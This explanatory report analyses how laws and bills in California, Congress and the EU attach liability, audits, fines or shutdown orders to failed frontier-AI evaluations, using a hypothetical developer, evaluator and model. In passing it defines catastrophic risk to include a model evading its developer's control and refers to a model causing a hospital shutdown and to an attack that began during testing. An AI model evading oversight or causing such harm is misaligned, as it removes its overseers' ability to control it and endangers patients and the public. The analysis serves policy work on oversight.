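Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who fears that differing state rules would disadvantage smaller developers. Weil argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A developer that considers the risk tiny expects to pay little and can go ahead, but it bears the cost if it is wrong.

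Most startups could be exempt. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and excludes companies that just build on those models. It might help small firms, because it would void contracts in which a large developer shifts its liability to them. Anthropic's June framework uses a lower computing threshold but covers only developers with over $500m in AI revenue or $1bn in annual research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

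The drawback of an exemption is that a small company with a dangerous model is least able to pay for a disaster, so the threat of damages deters it least. If such companies start training models that fail serious tests, lawmakers will need to rely more on insurance or a ban.

### When someone sues the evaluator

A company could sue its evaluator. If Northgate evaluated Larkspur, for example, Larkspur might claim that Northgate revealed trade secrets, broke its confidentiality agreement or damaged Larkspur's reputation with a false report. Northgate could defend itself by showing that the report was true, but a small non-profit might run out of money before it could do so.

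Researchers who test a public model without an agreement risk having their accounts suspended or being sued. A 2024 article published by the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited the kinds of testing that reveal flaws. A company that sued might rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or on the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. OpenAI had already accused *The New York Times* of hacking over tests the newspaper ran for its lawsuit against the company.

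The article proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to close their accounts. A researcher who loses an account also loses the means to do other work. OpenAI widened its own protections for researchers after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Speakers at an October 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker also called for legal protection for outside evaluators.

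A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, so a statute would be safer. It should protect people who follow reasonable disclosure rules, but still let companies sue someone who steals a model or publishes working attack instructions.

Victims might also sue the evaluator, for example if Northgate passed Heron after careless tests and the hospital relied on its report. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for a negligent audit, though it left open a claim for fraud. Courts worried that one mistake could ruin an auditor who owed a duty to everyone who read its report. They have been more willing to allow claims over physical injury. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval.

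An evaluator that holds a copy of a dangerous model takes on a different risk. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that gives a model to a trusted outside tester without noticing that a malicious insider works there. The insider steals the model and hurts people with it. Ramakrishnan argues that the victims could sue the developer for negligence. They could probably sue the tester too if it had been careless with security. In 2008 Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory had a duty to guard the anthrax it handled against theft and misuse.

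No evaluator could pay for a $20bn disaster. METR's fundraising commitments of around $71m would cover less than 0.4% of it. If one careless mistake could bankrupt an evaluator, evaluators would avoid the most dangerous models or qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could rely on them. But they shouldn't have complete immunity from liability, because that would remove one of the penalties that make slanting a report unprofitable.

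Lawmakers could cap what evaluators owe victims for honest mistakes, require them to carry insurance up to that cap, and leave them fully liable for reports they knew to be misleading. The cap would not protect an evaluator that hid Heron's failure in order to keep Larkspur as a client, but it could allow one that tested carefully and reached the wrong answer to stay in business.

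## Laws and bills that attach liability or a ban to evaluations

By December 2026, neither California nor the federal government had a law that penalised a frontier developer simply because its model failed an outside evaluation. Legislators had proposed many such laws, and California had nearly enacted one in 2024.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost over $100m to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500m of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required the developer to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, to withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained and, from 2026, to hire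 an outside auditor every year to check its compliance.

A bad audit would have given the state's attorney general evidence for a lawsuit, but the developer would have faced a penalty only if a court found that it had broken the law. If the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If Heron's training had used $150m of computing power, Larkspur's first fine could not have exceeded $15m. That is very little compared with a $20bn disaster, but the court could also have awarded damages and ordered Larkspur to stop.

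Larkspur would have argued that it took reasonable care. The bill listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies. None was conclusive, so a clean audit would have helped Larkspur's defence but not guaranteed its success.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions.

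His point about size is weaker against a rule based on test results, because a test measures what a model can do, regardless of how much it cost. But someone still has to decide which models to test. SB 53, Wiener's follow-up bill, which Newsom signed in 2025, also uses a computing threshold.

### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

Under the next attempt, the 2025 draft of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations would certify AI models. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes the reward for developers, a legal presumption that could protect them if someone sued over a certified model.

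The argument for the presumption was that companies needed a reason to seek voluntary certification, and that private certifiers could update their tests faster than a legislature could amend a statute. The argument against it was that developers would choose the most lenient certifier, and that an injured person would then have to rebut a presumption based on a certificate the developer had paid for.

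The protection was later removed. By January 2026 the bill had been redesigned so that a state commission would oversee the verifiers, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which names Fathom as the bill's sponsor. The final version also dropped the commission and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates the state registry of AI auditors.

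Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". No developer has to hire a verifier, and failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself.

This sentence refers only to an audit having taken place, not to its result. Larkspur could tell a jury that it had volunteered for an audit, and the hospital could reply with what the auditor found. A court might well have admitted both anyway, so SB 813 probably changes little at trial. However, the bill does make it hard for a developer to argue that a good audit settles the case.

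The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for verifiers. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market rates as long as no payment depends on the result, but they still face pressure to win renewals. McNerney argued in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was unable or unwilling to. But a developer that expects to fail can choose not to use California's verifiers.

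### What the FRONTIER Act does after a bad assessment

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest AI developers to hire an outside verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The requirement would apply to developers with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, both for models it sells and for those it uses internally.

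Safeguards are adequate under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure the benefits or the risk. It also means that a very useful model could pass at a level of catastrophic risk at which a less useful model would fail.

After an adverse report, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the outcome to Commerce and publish a redacted copy.

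A developer can be fined up to $1m per violation per day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government, but not for receiving a bad verdict. Unless later regulations made the verifier's recommendations compulsory, Larkspur could receive a very critical report, explain on time that it planned to do very little in response, and keep selling Heron.

Breaking its own policy would cost Larkspur more. The bill requires a wider group of developers, with over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending, to follow their published safety frameworks and pay for a yearly compliance audit. If Larkspur promised outside testers 30 days in its framework but gave them 10, the auditor's finding would be evidence of a violation that carries the same daily fine. Developers would have a reason to promise less, although Commerce would set minimum requirements.

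Under the bill, verifiers would face less liability than developers. A licensed verifier would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except when its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. However, it would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Reporting candidly would therefore protect the verifier's business, even though the developer still chooses and pays the verifier.

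### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1bn of property damage, for example by helping to develop a weapon or by evading its developer's control.

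The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or internal use, but could also ignore the referral or act without one. Because the Secretary makes the decision, a verifier's mistake can't by itself take a model off the market. However, a verifier that finds serious weaknesses but no imminent danger has no grounds for a referral.

Suppose that on 1 March Commerce orders Larkspur to withdraw Heron, without notice because the danger seems too close to allow it. Larkspur has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requests one on 11 March, the Secretary must decide by 10 April and show adequate evidence for the order. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time after making a new finding. Without a final order, the provisional one would lapse by 15 April.

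Larkspur could also end the order early by fixing the problem. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the case until the final order. A judge could then overturn that order only for reasons such as its being arbitrary or unlawful. Disobeying would cost up to $10m per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

### State law and the bill's prospects

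The FRONTIER Act contains no safe harbour, and it preserves generally applicable state laws, so the hospital could still sue Larkspur for negligence. But the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. The bill might not preempt SB 813, because SB 813 doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

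In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) warned of a gap if Congress overrides state law before the federal replacement works. She was discussing an OpenAI proposal, but the FRONTIER Act would create the same gap. Its limits on state law would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The six-monthly assessments would become compulsory only a year after Commerce had licensed a verifier able to take on clients.

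Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

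### Federal tests and shutdown powers

The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, while OpenAI's June blueprint would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate each frontier model before release. Khan thought that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private market. Khan also points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A failed evaluation would therefore inform the government but have no other automatic effect. The blueprint also supports liability for severe harm without a blanket safe harbour, but only as a general principle.

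The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make the Energy Department responsible for testing. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As introduced, the bill would bar developers who refuse to take part in the programme from deploying their models, but it sets no minimum score for the models.

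The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20m a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

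Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers regularly and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk on roughly the scale the FRONTIER Act uses, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval protects developers better against mistaken or politically motivated orders, but it also delays action when the danger is real.

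Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal is the strictest of those that depend on tests. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She hasn't yet turned the framework into a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, regardless of test results.

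In early December, Congress had no clear consensus on which of these ideas would make it into a final bill, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 explicitly extends the EU's existing liability for unsafe products to software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so a model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

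Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use solely for work, or the loss of private data. The hospital that Heron shut down therefore couldn't claim under the directive, though a patient whose treatment failed because of the shutdown might be able to.

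A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her case plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use, or if it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

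### Would a failed voluntary evaluation count?

Failing a voluntary evaluation wouldn't by itself create a presumption of defect, because a criterion that Northgate and Larkspur agreed on between themselves isn't a mandatory safety requirement. Nor is a commitment in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

The AI Act itself imposes binding duties, which include evaluating the most capable models and mitigating systemic risks. If Larkspur did neither, the patient could argue that it had broken a mandatory requirement. Larkspur would answer that these duties concern a developer's general risk management and aren't product safety requirements. Courts haven't settled this. Even if the patient won the argument, the breach would be Larkspur's failure to evaluate the model or mitigate risks, because the Act doesn't set a score that Heron must achieve.

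The report could still help the patient, because it would be evidence that Heron was less safe than people were entitled to expect. It could also help her show that a defect was likely, which is enough when the technology makes full proof excessively difficult.

Finally, it would weaken one of Larkspur's best defences. In most cases a company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it sold the product, though member states may restrict this defence. Larkspur could hardly argue that if Northgate had discovered the defect before release.

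Hiding the report would be even riskier. If a court ordered Larkspur to disclose it and Larkspur refused, the presumption of defect would apply even though the evaluation was voluntary. This makes hiding a bad result less advantageous, but a company would still have as much to gain from never asking for an evaluation.

### The Commission's power to restrict a model

The directive compensates people after an injury, whereas Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission act before anyone is hurt. The Commission can request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20bn, the limit is €600m.

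A failed private evaluation doesn't trigger this power automatically. Northgate's report might reach the Commission's AI Office, which can run its own evaluation, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. If that evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", the Commission can request mitigation. Separately, it can have the model restricted or withdrawn where it considers this necessary and appropriate.

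The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with Larkspur. If Larkspur offers adequate safeguards during it, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Larkspur can also challenge a decision in the EU's courts. Unlike the American emergency orders, a restriction doesn't require an imminent catastrophe and has no fixed expiry date. But the AI Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before release, so a dangerous model can stay on sale until officials act.

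A restriction could also help people who sue. Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider recalls and other safety interventions by the authorities. The Commission's decision could therefore support a patient's claim where Northgate's report alone might not.

### From no consequence to prohibition

The table starts with the laws and bills under which a failed evaluation has the least effect and ends with a ban on release without approval. The FRONTIER Act appears twice because it treats an ordinary bad assessment very differently from an imminent danger.

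| Text | Trigger | Consequence | Who decides | Developer's defence | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI's evaluation before release | No direct consequence; the result informs the government | The developer decides whether to release | None needed | Proposal |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Refusing the Energy Department's tests | No fixed consequence for failing; no deployment without taking part | Energy Department and courts | Take part in the tests | Not enacted |
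| SB 813 | An audit under a state standard | Evidence in a lawsuit | Judge or jury | Any ordinary defence | Signed; criteria due by 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act: ordinary assessment | The verifier finds safeguards inadequate | Report to Commerce and the public; fines only for breaking other duties | The verifier; courts for fines | Respond on time with a plan | In committee |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury from a defective product | Compensation; presumed defect if the developer withholds evidence or breaks a mandatory safety rule | National courts | Rebut the presumption, or show that nobody could have discovered the defect | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
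| SB 1047 | Lack of reasonable care, or release despite unreasonable risk | Fines, damages and court orders | Courts, if the attorney general sued | Reasonable care | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | Slowdown or shutdown | Department of Homeland Security | Show that the incident arose in structured testing | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, near-term catastrophic risk | Court order halting the model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Contest the evidence in court | Private draft |
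| FRONTIER Act: emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction, renewable every 90 days | Secretary of Commerce | Fix the problem, request a hearing or go to court | In committee |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Non-compliance or concern about systemic risk | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission | Offer binding commitments or go to court | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
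| Jayapal's charter framework | A high-risk system without federal approval | Prohibition of release | Federal government | Demonstrate safety in government tests | Framework without a bill |
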